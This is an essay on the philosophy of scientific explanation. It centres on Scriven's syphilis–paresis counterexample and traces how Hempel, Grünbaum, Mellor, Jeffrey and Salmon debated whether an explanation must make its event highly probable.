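# Scriven's paresis example and the dispute over explaining improbable events

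## Scriven's example and the models of explanation it challenges

Michael Scriven published the paresis example, a well-known counterexample in the philosophy of science, in a 1959 article on evolutionary theory. He used it to oppose the view that explaining an event means showing that one should have expected it. In the example, doctors explain a patient's general paresis, a severe brain disease, by pointing to syphilis that the patient caught years earlier and never had treated. The explanation seems sound because only people with untreated syphilis get paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never get it, so someone who had known only about the infection would have expected the patient not to get paresis.

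Scriven's main opponent was Carl Hempel, who developed his account of scientific explanation between 1948 and 1965. Most later writers either built on that account or argued with it. Scriven and Hempel disagreed about whether science can explain improbable events and, if so, what such an explanation would have to contain.

### The disease and its frequency

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that progresses in stages. In the primary stage, a painless sore appears where the bacteria entered. A rash and fever follow in the secondary stage, usually within months, and then the symptoms go away. The latent stage comes next. It can last for decades, and in most untreated people it lasts for life. In the rest, the infection eventually causes tertiary syphilis, which is serious damage to, for instance, the heart or the nervous system. Paresis is one form of tertiary syphilis. It typically begins ten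 to twenty-five years after infection, with failing memory and personality changes, and progresses to dementia and paralysis. Before effective treatment existed, patients usually died within a few years. Penicillin, used against syphilis since the 1940s, prevents paresis by curing the infection.

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, says that "about 25%" of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, which is far too high. The best evidence comes from Oslo, where the physician Caesar Boeck withheld the mercury treatments of his day from nearly 2,000 patients between 1891 and 1910 because he thought they did more harm than good. Trygve Gjestland re-examined the records in 1955 and found paresis in about 3% of the men and just under 2% of the women. Salmon may have been thinking of the share of untreated patients who develop late complications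 of any kind, which is much closer to 25%.

The difference hardly matters for Scriven's argument, which requires only a frequency below one half, so that "no paresis" is the better forecast. The lower figure makes his case more vivid, because the forecast fails for only two or three patients in a hundred on the Oslo numbers, compared with one in four on Salmon's.

### Explanation by deduction

Hempel developed his first model of explanation with Paul Oppenheim. Their paper *The Logic of Explanation* (1948) starts with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops slightly and then climbs fast. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. This account combines particular circumstances (a glass tube containing mercury was put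 into hot water) with general laws about the conduction of heat and the expansion of glass and mercury. The drop and the rise follow logically from the circumstances and the laws together.

Hempel called this pattern deductive-nomological (D-N) explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, law. The *explanandum* is the statement of the fact to be explained, and the *explanans* is the set of laws and particular facts offered to explain it. In a sound D-N explanation, the explanandum follows deductively from the explanans, and at least one general law is necessary for the deduction. The explanans must also be testable and true.

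A true generalization is not always a law. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), imagines a school board whose members are all bald. Harry Smith's membership does not explain his baldness, and joining the board would not make another man bald. The law that gases expand when heated, by contrast, also covers gases that nobody has heated yet.

The paresis case also involves a universal generalization, that everyone with paresis has had untreated syphilis. From this and a patient's paresis, one can deduce the earlier syphilis. But a D-N explanation would have to deduce the paresis from the syphilis. That requires the converse generalization, that everyone with untreated syphilis gets paresis, which is false. So the doctors' explanation, as they give it, is not a D-N explanation.

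### The symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim argued that anyone who had known the laws and circumstances beforehand could have used the same argument to predict what the mercury in the thermometer would do. From this and similar cases, they concluded that the difference between explaining and predicting lies in the situation of the person giving the argument. Someone who explains already knows that the event has happened and looks for premises from which it follows, while someone who predicts starts with the premises. On their view, an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had its explanans been available in time.

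Hempel and Oppenheim knew that people accept many explanations that fall short of this standard, but treated them as incomplete because they leave out some of the required laws and conditions. For example, we say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, although nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone.

The claim came to be known as the symmetry thesis, and Hempel later divided it in two:

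- Every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction.
- Every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

Hempel had doubts about the claim that predictions are potential explanations. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a high fever, but the spots do not seem to explain the fever. Hempel left that half of the thesis open, but he defended without reservation the other half, that explanations are potential predictions, which Scriven attacked.

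### Scriven's argument

As Hempel reports it, with the steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. "The only cause of paresis is syphilis."
2. This patient had syphilis (and, to fill in the medicine, nobody treated it).
3. The syphilis therefore explains why the patient has paresis.
4. Only a small percentage of syphilitics develop paresis. On the evidence that the patient had syphilis, we should therefore have predicted that paresis would not occur.
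5. So some adequate explanations are not potential predictions.

The forecast in step 4 is hard to fault. The argument depends mainly on the claim that syphilis explains the paresis, which Scriven supports by elimination. If only syphilis can cause paresis, and a patient has paresis, then syphilis caused it. This reasoning does not depend on how often syphilis leads to paresis. Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain such a rare consequence.

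Scriven also used cases in which people learn the crucial part of the explanation only from the outcome. In one such case, a bridge collapses, and investigators rule out excessive load and external damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that fatigue caused the collapse. They could not have predicted it, because their only proof that the fatigue was severe enough is that the bridge fell. Hempel had a good answer to this case. His thesis is that if somebody had known the fatigue was that severe, they could have predicted the collapse, and this can be true even though nobody knew. But the same answer does not work for the paresis case, at least if the explanans contains only the syphilis. Even if a doctor had diagnosed the infection twenty years before the first symptom of paresis, the right forecast would still have been that the patient would not develop it.

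Scriven's example rests on a different idea of explanation from Hempel's. Hempel takes an explanation to be an argument that includes laws when fully stated, while Scriven takes it to be, in many cases, just a statement that cites one particular fact to account for another. Salmon illustrates the difference with a car radiator that burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. If someone challenges this explanation, one can cite the law that water expands when it freezes. On Hempel's view, the law was a part of the explanation that the speaker had left out as obvious, whereas on Scriven's view the explanation was already complete and the law justifies it. One can read "the only cause of paresis is syphilis" in the same way, as a justification for citing the patient's infection that need not make the paresis deducible, or even likely.

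### The argument about evolution

Paresis was a supporting example in Scriven's article, whose main subject was evolutionary biology. He argued that biologists can explain what has evolved although they cannot predict what will evolve. Stephen Toulmin made a similar argument in 1961, writing that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, yet many competent scientists credited the theory with great explanatory power. Scriven rejected the symmetry thesis, whose defenders must either find predictions in Darwin's theory or conclude that it explains less than biologists think.

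Philosophers can argue at length about how much evolutionary theory explains, as Hempel did against Toulmin. He distinguished the story of evolution, which describes what creatures appeared and died out when, from the theory of mutation and natural selection, and he thought that people often mistake the story for an explanation. This objection is harder to raise about the paresis case, because the cause is a single well-understood infection and nobody doubts that the patient's paresis came from it.

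### Hempel's statistical model

Scriven's target in 1959 was the symmetry thesis. He cannot have been aiming at Hempel's requirement that a statistical explanation make its explanandum highly probable, because Hempel had not yet published a model of statistical explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim had remarked in 1948 that some explanations rest on statistical laws, but had set such explanations aside as a difficult special problem. Hempel published his first full model in 1962 and a much improved version in 1965. Scriven's example became an objection to the high-probability requirement once Hempel had formulated it.

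Hempel, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), brings in the new kind of explanation by a comparison. A crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts do that. John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he received penicillin, and *almost* all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. The word "almost" destroys the deduction, since both premises could be true and Jones could still have stayed ill. What remains is an inductive argument, and Hempel called the pattern inductive-statistical (I-S) explanation. In its simplest form it looks like this:

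$$
\begin{array}{l}
P(G \mid F) = r \\
Fb \\
\hline\hline
Gb
\end{array}
\quad [r]
$$

The first line is the statistical law that a case of kind *F* has probability *r* of also being of kind *G*. In the example, *F* is a streptococcus infection treated with penicillin, *G* is quick recovery, and *b* is Jones's illness. The double line marks an inductive step, and the *r* in brackets is how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Hempel rejected writing the conclusion as "*b* is probably *G*", because a statement on its own is either true or false, and is probable only relative to some body of evidence.

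For Hempel, such an argument counts as an explanation only if *r* is fairly close to 1. He declined to name a minimum because any particular number, such as .8, would be arbitrary. In one of his examples, a white ball is drawn from an urn containing 999 white balls and one black ball. The contents of the urn explain this result because they give it a probability of .999.

If *F* is untreated syphilis and *G* is paresis, *r* is about .02 or .03 at the Oslo rates, too low to explain anything by Hempel's standard. Worse, if *G* is the absence of paresis, *r* rises to about .97, and the schema yields a strong argument that this patient, who in fact has paresis, would not have it.

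The penicillin case raised its own difficulty. Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin, and very few patients with a resistant strain recover quickly. If Jones had caught one, a second argument of the same form, also with true premises, would make it nearly certain that he would *not* recover quickly. Deductive arguments never conflict in this way, because true premises cannot validly lead to contradictory conclusions. Hempel had noticed the problem in 1962 and illustrated it with classes of cases that he constructed for the purpose. In 1965 he added the resistant strain and a version in which Jones is in his eighties and has a weak heart.

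His remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, an I-S explanation must take its probability from the narrowest reference class (the group of cases within which one assesses a probability) to which the event is currently known to belong. One may ignore a known detail only if it does not affect the probability. A physicist who explains how much of a radon sample has decayed can leave out its temperature, which does not affect the decay, but a doctor who knows that the strain was resistant cannot use the recovery rate for streptococcus infections in general. Since we already know that Jones recovered, the narrowest class might seem to be "treated patients who recovered", in which the probability of recovery is trivially 1. Hempel therefore made one exception to the requirement, excluding probabilities that hold by mathematics alone.

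Whether an I-S explanation is acceptable therefore depends on what people know at the time, a consequence Hempel accepted. In the paresis case, as long as nobody knows of a feature that distinguishes the syphilitics who will get the disease, untreated syphilitics as a whole remain the right reference class, and the probability of paresis stays low.

### What the example leaves standing

Salmon distinguishes a narrower symmetry thesis, which covers only D-N explanations, from a broader one that also covers I-S explanations. The narrower thesis says that every D-N explanation could have served as a prediction. Scriven's example does not count against it, because syphilis gives no D-N explanation of paresis. The conclusion of a D-N explanation follows from its premises, so anyone who had the premises in time could have predicted it. Salmon applied the same reasoning to evolution. He believed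 that evolutionary biology is a statistical theory, and if it is, Scriven's remarks about it count at most against the broader thesis. He also thought that critics of the 1948 article had paid too little attention to its explicit statement that some explanations are statistical.

This defence is sound, but it protects only the claim about D-N explanations, which Hempel himself called almost trivially true because it amounts only to the claim that the deductions are valid. He wanted a broader principle, and in 1965 he stated that any rationally acceptable explanation of a particular event must show that the event was to be expected, if not with certainty then at least with reasonable probability. Salmon found the paresis case "quite telling" against this principle. Hempel could keep it only by denying that syphilis alone explains the patient's paresis.

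## The case for requiring high probability

Hempel denied that a patient's untreated syphilis explains his paresis. He thought that someone who accepts an explanation should be able to say "That explains it", and that nobody can say so while the event still looks unlikely. Suppose a family asks why the patient has paresis, and a doctor answers that he once had untreated syphilis and that two or three in a hundred such people develop the disease. The family could reasonably reply that, on those figures, they would have expected him not to develop it. The doctor's answer therefore fails Hempel's condition of adequacy, which requires an explanation to give good grounds for expecting the event.

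Hempel granted that someone who asks for an explanation may not need evidence that the fact is true. The family can see that the patient is ill, and someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do. By contrast, someone who asks why a hurricane should veer out into the Atlantic, as a forecaster says it will, wants reasons to believe the forecast. Hempel claimed that a good explanation of a fact also provides reasons to believe it, even if nobody needs them. Providing such reasons is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. Measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field varies from day to day, but they don't explain why it does, because they include no law.

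Hempel's requirement also fits his preference for deductive explanation. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, compared Hempel's God to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows all the laws of nature and enough about the world's state to deduce everything that happens. The demon would explain every event deductively, and people need statistical explanations only because they know less. On this picture, a probability near 1 is the closest they can come to a deduction, and a probability of .03 is far too low to come close.

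### The sweepstakes

Hempel replied that syphilis alone cannot explain an outcome as rare as paresis. He argued that a condition that the laws of nature make necessary for an event does not, in general, explain the event. Otherwise, we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes, a lottery tied to horse races, by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

The lottery analogy closely fits the logic of the paresis case. Nobody wins without a ticket or gets paresis without syphilis, but most people with a ticket don't win and most people with syphilis don't get paresis. If Scriven's principle were that anything necessary for an outcome explains it, the analogy would refute it. So would a simpler case, since nobody gets paresis without a brain, yet having a brain does not explain the disease.

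But Scriven called syphilis the only *cause* of paresis, and syphilis contributes more to paresis than a ticket does to winning a lottery. The bacteria invade the brain and damage it, whereas a ticket only makes its owner eligible for a prize that the draw and the race then decide. Hempel's phrase "in general" allows that some necessary conditions do explain, and the lottery example doesn't show that syphilis isn't one of them.

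The two cases also differ in what the listener already knows. Anyone who asks how a man won the sweepstakes knows that he had a ticket and roughly what must have happened next. "He bought a ticket" sounds weak partly because the listener already knows it and partly because it leaves out the informative details. With paresis, the listener may well not know about the infection, and the doctor has no further details to leave out. So the ticket answer might be bad for reasons unrelated to its low probability.

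The analogy shows that Scriven needs more than a necessary condition, but to show that he needs a high probability, Hempel has to rely on his condition of adequacy.

### Filling in the explanans

Stephen Barker, an American philosopher, had offered a similar case in 1961. A patient shows all the symptoms of pneumonia, sickens and dies. Barker said he could explain the death because he knew what had killed the patient, but he could not definitely have predicted it because pneumonia is usually not fatal.

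Hempel asked what "pneumonia killed him" means here. If it means only that the patient had pneumonia, it does not explain the death, since most patients survive. If it means that he had very severe pneumonia, and perhaps that he was elderly or weak, it may explain the death with fair probability. But a doctor who had known these facts beforehand could have predicted the death with the same probability.

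This is a good answer for pneumonia, where doctors know what makes a case dangerous. Scriven's doctors know of nothing comparable that picks out the syphilitics who will get paresis. For cases like theirs Hempel had a different proposal, which he worked out for skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some skin cancers, but most exposed people never develop one. When a cancer does follow, Hempel suggested, the full explanation has three parts:

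- This person received strong ultraviolet radiation.
- This person is radiation-sensitive.
- Radiation-sensitive people develop skin cancer when they receive strong radiation.

The cancer follows deductively from these premises. Nobody could have predicted it, but only because there was no test for sensitivity except waiting to see who got cancer. Hempel called such an explanation "self-evidencing", because the event itself supplies indispensable evidence for one of the premises. He argued that the explanation is not circular, because the cancer is our evidence that the person was sensitive but is not itself a premise. Astronomers reason the same way when they explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by hydrogen in its atmosphere, even if the lines are their only evidence of the hydrogen.

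On this pattern, "he had syphilis" is shorthand for "he had syphilis and was susceptible to paresis". The proposal accounts rather well for the appeal of Scriven's example. Hempel could say that we find the doctors' explanation satisfying because we already know from the outcome that the patient was susceptible, and we add this to the explanation without noticing.

But the comparison with the star makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Chemists can study hydrogen in a laboratory, so "there is hydrogen in that star" means much more than "that star produces these lines". Until someone finds an independent test, "he was susceptible" means little more than that he was the sort of person who gets paresis from syphilis. Hempel replied, correctly, that such a test is conceivable. But without an actual test, the doctors have only the outline of an explanation, and they must also assume that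 the patients differ in some way a test could detect.

### Grünbaum's defence of symmetry

In *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology* (1962), the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued that Scriven and other critics had conflated two asymmetries, one in what people can assert and the other in what they can infer from an explanans. We can often assert that an event happened when nobody could have asserted beforehand that it would, because we have records of the past and usually none of the future. Grünbaum held that the symmetry thesis is only about inference, and that an explanans supports its explanandum equally well whether the event is past or future.

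His distinction applies to paresis. Once the patient falls ill, a doctor can assert that he has the disease, though nobody could have twenty years earlier. But the doctor knows this from examining him. The old infection supports "he has paresis" no better than it supported "he will have paresis", and at the Oslo rates that support is .02 or .03 both times. So if the infection was too weak a basis for predicting paresis, it is just as weak a basis for inferring it afterward.

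Grünbaum is right that no one can infer the paresis from the syphilis, but Scriven claimed only that the syphilis explains it. Grünbaum's objection defeats Scriven's claim only if explaining an event means inferring it from the explanans, which Scriven disputed. Scriven replied to Grünbaum in 1962 and 1963, and continued to hold that explanation and prediction are asymmetric.

Grünbaum also had to address predictions from mere indicators. A sudden drop in a barometer is a good basis for predicting a storm but does not explain it, because a change in air pressure produces both. Grünbaum answered that such cases reveal no asymmetry in scientific *understanding*. He may be right, since a bare barometer reading gives little understanding before or after the storm. But this revises Hempel's thesis, which compared explanations with predictions, and the barometer still gives a prediction that is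 not an explanation. The revision also does little to defend Hempel in the paresis case, where the problem is an apparent explanation that could not have been a prediction.

### Hempel's change of mind

Hempel's 1965 essay describes explanation in two ways, and the tension between them may have made the high-probability requirement easier to give up. Salmon points out in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that near the beginning of the essay, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, while at the end, explanations show that phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", or network of laws. He credits Peter Railton, who wrote his dissertation on explanation in 1980, with the closely related point that an event can fit the laws perfectly without being one to expect. For example, a particular radioactive atom may be very unlikely to decay within the next minute, yet physicists know the statistical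 law that governs its decay. Railton thought Hempel should have kept the idea that explanations fit events into laws and dropped the requirement that they show the events were to be expected.

Hempel himself gave up the high-probability requirement in a postscript he wrote in 1976 for the German edition of his essay. There he discussed the criticisms of Salmon and Richard Jeffrey, who both held that an explanation can be good even when the event's probability is low.

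### Mellor's gap

The Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor defended the high-probability requirement in *Probable Explanation* (1976), though he agreed with Jeffrey and Salmon that Hempel had defended it badly. High probability is a virtue in an inference because it makes the conclusion safe to assert, but people who ask for an explanation already know the conclusion. The more certain they are that something happened, the less they need to infer it, yet they may want an explanation even more.

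Mellor's own argument starts from the claim that people ask for explanations when they know that something is the case but, for all else they know, it might have been otherwise. Mathematicians seldom ask, because they usually learn that a theorem is true by proving it, and the proof also shows that it could not have been false. Historians ask constantly, because they study events that, for all else they know, need not have happened. For example, they ask why Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia signed a pact in 1939, since the two did not look like inevitable allies.

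A deductive explanation from causes shows that, given the causes and the laws, nothing else could have happened. When the causes are unknown, or when there may be no sufficient cause, as with radioactive decay, a statistical explanation can at least reduce the possibility that the event might not have occurred. Mellor took probability to measure how much of that possibility remains. If the explanans gives the event a probability of .95, only a little remains. Untreated syphilis gives paresis a probability of about .03, so citing it leaves the possibility almost as large as before.

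This is a better defence than Hempel's, since it does not confuse explaining an event with proving that it occurred. It also makes deductive explanation the limiting case of statistical explanation, in which the probability reaches 1. But it is not obvious that the gap can be larger or smaller. An event with a probability of .95 still might not have happened, so the probability does not explain why it *had* to happen. Salmon, who raised this kind of objection, read Mellor as relying on degrees of necessity. He thought nobody could define these without an arbitrary choice of starting probabilities, and he concluded that an explanation which shows what had to happen must be deductive. The charge of arbitrariness seems weak for diseases, where the probabilities come from medical records. Salmon's conclusion is harder to reject, because even a very high recorded frequency does not show that an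 event had to happen.

Even if gaps can be larger or smaller, the argument supports ranking explanations by the probability they give the event, not setting a minimum. It implies that an explanation that gives a probability of .95 is better than one that gives .6, which is better than one that gives .03, but not that the last explains nothing.

### Raising a probability and making it high

Mellor did draw a line, well below Hempel's "fairly close to 1". A smoker's lung cancer, he wrote, is not well explained while its probability is under one half. Yet people do say that smoking explains the cancer, and most smokers die of something else first. To deal with this, Mellor separated two things that an explanation can do. Let *A* be the cancer, *B* the smoking, and *K* the background knowledge that everyone in the conversation shares. The smoking *raises* the probability of the cancer if

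$$
P(A \mid B \,\&\, K) > P(A \mid \text{not-}B \,\&\, K).
$$

The smoking (B) and the background knowledge (K) together make the probability of the cancer (A) *high* only if $P(A \mid B \,\&\, K)$ is large. Raising the probability and making it high can both count as explaining, in different senses, but Mellor thought making it high was more fundamental. On his view, the only point of raising a probability is to help make it high.

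Mellor then applied the distinction to Scriven's example, arguing that "prediction" has the same two senses as "explanation". Syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to about .03, so in the weaker sense it explains paresis. It also supports prediction in that sense, since a doctor has much better reason to predict paresis for someone who has had syphilis than for someone who hasn't. In the stronger sense syphilis neither explains paresis nor lets anyone predict it, because the probability stays far below one half. According to Mellor, Scriven made the thesis look false by taking explanation in the weaker sense and prediction in the stronger.

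The diagnosis restores the symmetry, but it concedes that syphilis explains paresis in an ordinary sense of the word, which may be all that Scriven's doctors meant. Whether the concession matters depends on Mellor's claim that raising a probability is worthwhile only as a step towards making it high. He asserts this more than he argues for it. Doctors seem to value knowing that syphilis caused a case of paresis, even though they don't expect the probability of paresis to come near one half.

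### A test for explanations

Mellor also argued, against Jeffrey and Salmon, that nothing explains an outcome if it would equally have explained the outcome's absence. Deductive explanations automatically meet this condition, but Jeffrey accepted that his view does not. He thought that if a fair coin lands tails ten times in a row, the fairness of the coin and the laws of chance explain the result as well as they would explain any other.

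Mellor replied that a run of ten tails is also a run that is not all heads, but that these are two different facts. The fairness of the coin explains why the ten tosses were not all heads, which had a probability of 1,023 in 1,024, but not why they were all tails, which had a probability of 1 in 1,024. Jeffrey had said that there is nothing more to know about why the tails came up. Mellor agreed, but did not think this made what we know an explanation.

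Another man might have untreated syphilis all his life and never develop paresis. Everything that Scriven's doctors cite about their patient's past would be true of him too. If the infection and the Oslo rates explain the patient's paresis simply because they are the relevant facts, they explain equally well why the other man never developed it. That seems wrong, and it is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that citing the relevant facts is enough to explain an event.

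It is less of a difficulty for Scriven. Syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to .03 and so lowers the probability of escaping it from 1 to .97. Someone who thinks a factor explains what it makes more probable can say that the infection explains the first man's illness but not the second man's good health. Mellor saw that raising a probability is enough to pass his test. He discussed a weedkiller that strips the leaves from 80% of the poison oak sprayed with it, and remarked that the spraying would explain the loss of leaves, but not their survival, even if it worked on only 40% of plants. But if 40% is enough, the test gives no reason to exclude 3%.

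The stricter standard gives an awkward result for the second man. His infection and the Oslo rates make it about 97% probable that he would escape paresis, so they seem to explain why he did, although the infection was the one thing that put him at risk. Mellor could reply that the low rate explains his escape and the infection does not. But he would then be judging the infection by whether it raises the probability of the outcome, as Scriven's side can in the first man's case.

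Salmon rejected the test altogether. He thought it appeals to people because they rightly suspect theories that fit whatever happens, as when a family attributes a patient's death to God's will and would have explained his recovery the same way. Salmon objected to that explanation because nobody can find out independently what God wills. A statistical law, by contrast, assigns a definite probability to each possible outcome, and scientists can check those probabilities, including the low ones, against the evidence.

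## Salmon's account: explanation by statistical relevance

### High probability without explanation

Salmon argued in *Statistical Explanation* (1971) that an explanation needs relevant facts, and that a high probability does not guarantee relevance. In one of his examples, John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as almost everyone who does this does. This information makes his recovery highly probable, just as the information about penicillin does in Hempel's example of Jones's streptococcus infection. But it doesn't explain the recovery, because almost all colds clear up within a week whatever the patient takes.

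Salmon at first thought that the trouble affected only statistical explanations. Then the philosopher Henry Kyburg gave him a deductive case. Someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt and puts it in water. All table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so it follows deductively from true premises that the sample dissolves, but the spell makes no difference. Salmon added the example of a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so the outcome again follows from true premises, but he could not have become pregnant without the pills either.

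These cases show that high probability is not enough for an explanation, but not that it is unnecessary. Salmon admitted that a small repair to Hempel's rule of maximal specificity would exclude them. Hempel would only have to require the *broadest* class that satisfies the rule. People with colds recover at the same rate whether or not they take vitamin C, so the explanation would leave out the vitamin C. Hempel could then require both relevance and high probability. To show that even this requirement is too strong, Salmon needed a good explanation of an outcome that remains improbable, so he turned to paresis.

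### Dividing the reference class

Salmon's own account keeps the relevance and drops the high probability. A factor *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* within a reference class *A* if

$$
P(B \mid A \,\&\, C) \neq P(B \mid A).
$$

In one of Salmon's examples, the probability that John Smith will live another ten years depends on his age, his work as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer, but not on his eye colour or his licence plate number.

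To explain why a particular case turned out as it did, one proceeds as follows.

1. Take the reference class from the question. Someone who asks why this person has paresis is asking about a member of the class of people.
2. Divide the class by every relevant factor until each part is homogeneous, so that no further factor would split it into groups with different probabilities.
3. State the probability of the outcome in every part.
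4. Say which part the case belongs to.

Written out, the statistical-relevance (S-R) explanation of why *x*, a member of *A*, is also *B* looks like this:

$$
\begin{array}{l}
P(B \mid A \,\&\, C_1) = p_1 \\
P(B \mid A \,\&\, C_2) = p_2 \\
\quad\vdots \\
P(B \mid A \,\&\, C_n) = p_n \\
x \text{ belongs to } A \,\&\, C_k
\end{array}
$$

No two parts may have the same probability. This condition excludes the dissolving spell, since salt under a spell and ordinary salt are equally likely to dissolve and so belong in one part.

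Like Hempel, Salmon had to rule out dividing a class by the outcome itself, so he counted only factors that one can identify without knowing the outcome. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, and every ball drawn with the left hand is red. The hand used is a legitimate factor, but "drawing a ball whose colour lies at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" is not, because one has to see the ball to know whether the description applies.

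People often don't know whether a class is homogeneous. Salmon called a class epistemically homogeneous if nobody knows how to divide it further, and practically homogeneous if somebody could divide it but doing so would be too much trouble, as when it would mean measuring exactly how a coin leaves the hand. He developed these ideas for prediction before he applied them to explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, his teacher Hans Reichenbach advised judging a single case by the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class, because needless narrowing throws away evidence.

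### Why the explanation is not an argument

Unlike Hempel's schema, the S-R schema has no conclusion. Salmon thought that an explanation assembles the facts relevant to an event, and that these facts may make the event more or less probable.

He illustrated this with a game played with two crooked pennies. One lands heads 90% of the time, the other lands tails 90% of the time, and the players use them equally often, so the overall probability of heads is .5. Suppose a toss lands heads, and the players turn out to have used the penny biased towards tails. Learning this lowers the probability of heads from .5 to .1. Salmon held that the toss is still explained, since we now know which penny was used and how often it lands heads. If the players add a fair penny to the game and that penny lands heads, the probability stays at .5, and he thought that this toss has an explanation too.

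Many people would say instead that the coin landed heads *in spite of* the bias towards tails. Salmon knew his verdict would meet resistance, which he attributed to the habit of thinking of explanations as arguments.

He also had a more general objection to that habit, based on Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic. Suppose we may accept any conclusion with a probability of at least .99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize, each ticket has a .999 probability of losing, so we may accept of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. Carnap concluded that inductive logic should assign probabilities to hypotheses but not accept them. Salmon agreed about single events.

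This objection to Hempel is weaker than it looks. The contradiction comes from accepting the false claim that no ticket won, whereas people explain only what they already know to be true. But the lottery is still a problem for a probability threshold on explanations. After the draw, Hempel can explain why each of the 999 losing tickets lost, since each loss had a probability of .999. He cannot explain why *all* of them lost, because that had a probability of only .001. Hempel accepted that statistical explanations don't always combine, but on Salmon's account they do, because he sets no minimum probability.

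### Paresis in a population of 100,000

The numbers below are invented to make the paresis case easier to follow. The rate of paresis is higher than in the Oslo records.

| Group | People | Cases of paresis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Untreated latent syphilis | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |

An S-R explanation of one patient's paresis consists of the last two probabilities and the statement that he had untreated latent syphilis. It fails Hempel's standard because 0.05 is far below 1, but it meets Salmon's because the infection raises the probability of paresis a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05. The infection would still be relevant if the difference were much smaller.

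The group without syphilis is perfectly homogeneous, since nobody in it gets paresis. The group with syphilis is homogeneous only as far as anyone knows, and Salmon called the explanation the most adequate one possible given what was then known. According to the encyclopedia article he cited on this point, 28 in 100 untreated patients developed serious late outcomes, including paresis. This is probably the source of his later figure of 25%.

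Salmon also proposed a measure of how far a class is from being homogeneous. It is the squared difference between each member's probability in the whole class and in their own part of it, averaged over the class and multiplied by 4 so that the result lies between 0 and 1. A mixture of tosses with a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, used equally often, scores 1. The invented population, divided by syphilis, scores about 0.0001, because 99% of the people don't have syphilis, and learning this moves their probability only from 0.0005 to 0. The measure describes what we learn about people on average from the division, which is a poor guide to how well the division explains the illness of one of the fifty.

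Salmon replied to Scriven's argument about prediction that an explanation gives the best possible grounds for predicting *whether* an event will happen, and that sometimes the right prediction is that it probably won't. With the invented numbers, a doctor who knew of the infection should have offered odds of 19 to 1 against paresis, and the facts that justify those odds also explain the illness. This keeps a kind of symmetry between explanation and prediction, although not the kind Hempel wanted.

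### Relevant and irrelevant necessary conditions

Salmon agreed with Hempel that necessary conditions do not in general explain events. A boy must have been born to become a juvenile delinquent, but his birth does not help explain his delinquency. On Salmon's account, birth is irrelevant because every boy has been born, so it does not divide the class of boys. Untreated syphilis does divide the class of people, into a part where the probability of paresis is 0.05 and a part where it is 0, so Salmon called it a *relevant* necessary condition. Having a brain is also necessary for paresis, but it is irrelevant because all people have one.

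Hempel's sweepstakes ticket, however, is statistically relevant to winning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one million of a country's four million adults hold one ticket each, and that one ticket wins first prize. The probability of winning is 1 in 4 million among all adults, 1 in a million among ticket-holders and 0 among the rest. Like syphilis, the ticket is also a necessary condition, so anyone who accepts Salmon's reason for saying that syphilis explains paresis must accept that the ticket helps to explain the win.

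This is easier to accept than Hempel's use of the example suggests. If a child asks why her uncle won the sweepstakes when her father never does, and her father never buys a ticket, "your uncle bought a ticket" is a good answer. It sounds empty when the question is about a ticket-holder, and Salmon's account explains why. Having a ticket does not divide the class of ticket-holders, just as having been born does not divide the class of boys. Likewise, if someone asks why this *untreated syphilitic* developed paresis, citing syphilis does not help, because the infection is already part of the question.

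Salmon can thus treat the lottery ticket and the syphilis infection alike and still hold that the infection explains the paresis. But the probabilities in the two cases don't reflect the difference between damaging a brain and making someone eligible for a prize.

### Jeffrey on improbable outcomes

Richard Jeffrey reached a similar view of improbable events in a paper he first presented in 1967, which Salmon called "superb". As Mellor quotes him, Jeffrey considered two tosses of a fair coin, in which the probability of at least one head is 3/4. If a head came up, he would explain this by saying that the process is random, that each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and that the tosses are independent. He would give the same explanation if both tosses landed tails. He would add only that the probable happened in the first case and the improbable in the second, and he thought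 the explanation equally strong in both. He reasoned the same way about ten tails in a row.

Jeffrey thus openly accepted that the same facts would explain both an outcome and its absence, which Mellor objected to. Salmon is committed to this as well, because a factor that changes the probability of an outcome also changes the probability that it won't occur. In the invented population, 950 of the 1,000 syphilitics never develop paresis. The S-R explanation of why they don't lists the same groups as the explanation of why the other 50 do, and it places all 1,000 in the same group. The only difference is that the first explanation gives a probability of 0.95 and the second gives 0.05.

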